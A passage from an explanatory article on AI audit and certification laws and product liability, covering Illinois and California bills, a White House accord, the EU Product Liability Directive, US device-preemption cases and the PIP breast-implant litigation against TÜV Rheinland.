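Suppose a patient takes an overdose that a certified chatbot recommended. Under the immunity version, the patient would have had no claim against the developer, even with strong evidence of carelessness. Under the enacted law, the developer can show the court its audit, but the patient can point out that the auditor never tested advice about doses, which gives the court a reason to examine what the audit covered.

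BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that the bill risked favouring particular methods of assessment too early. It also warned that people might expect a state-designated verifier even where other forms of accountability would be more suitable. The law's disclaimer may not prevent this, since a buyer who sees that a "state-designated" organisation assessed a product could easily assume the state approves of the product.

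California's Assembly Bill 1405, also signed into law on 9 September, is about registering auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Its 2025 version would have set minimum standards for audits under state laws (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). Registration can help a buyer identify a qualified auditor, but it doesn't establish anything about an AI system.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

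| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Internal controls |
| Against what | The law's requirements and the developer's own framework | State law, using methods the auditor proposes | No binding legal standard |
| Who audits | An independent third party | An organisation the state has designated | An external auditor |
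| Required? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Effect of passing on liability | No immunity; other legal claims remain | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | No legal protection |

### When a certified product harms someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

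Under the directive, the court presumes that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the manufacturer can rebut this. If the product met every requirement, the court still doesn't presume that it was safe. Compliance is a complete defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

If a robot arm sold for the home hits a child whose hand moved faster than the arm's safety proof assumes, a court could find the arm defective and hold the manufacturer liable, even if the arm has a valid CE mark and the proof is correct.

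The directive also helps people who can't explain how a complicated AI system failed. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for them to prove one and they show that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence.

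In the United States, official approval can protect a manufacturer much more. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection for a device that had only passed the easier test of substantial equivalence. Most AI medical devices reached the market through that easier route, so their manufacturers generally can't rely on *Riegel*.

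People may also want to sue the certifier, especially if the manufacturer is bankrupt. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received breast implants in 2008 made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). French authorities discovered in 2010 that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone, and the company collapsed. Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system, for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always with notice, and had not tested the implants or examined PIP's business records.

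In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their obligations. The court left compensation for patients to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because she hadn't shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

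In other PIP cases, however, the same German court accepted in 2020 that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaches its duties, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A certifier's liability therefore depends on the country, the assessment it agreed to do and the warnings it received.

EU rules for medical devices now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Where a notified body certifies a biometric system, the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced. A dishonest provider could show the auditors a safer version of its model than the one its customers use, so the auditors would need to check that the model they are shown is the one in use.
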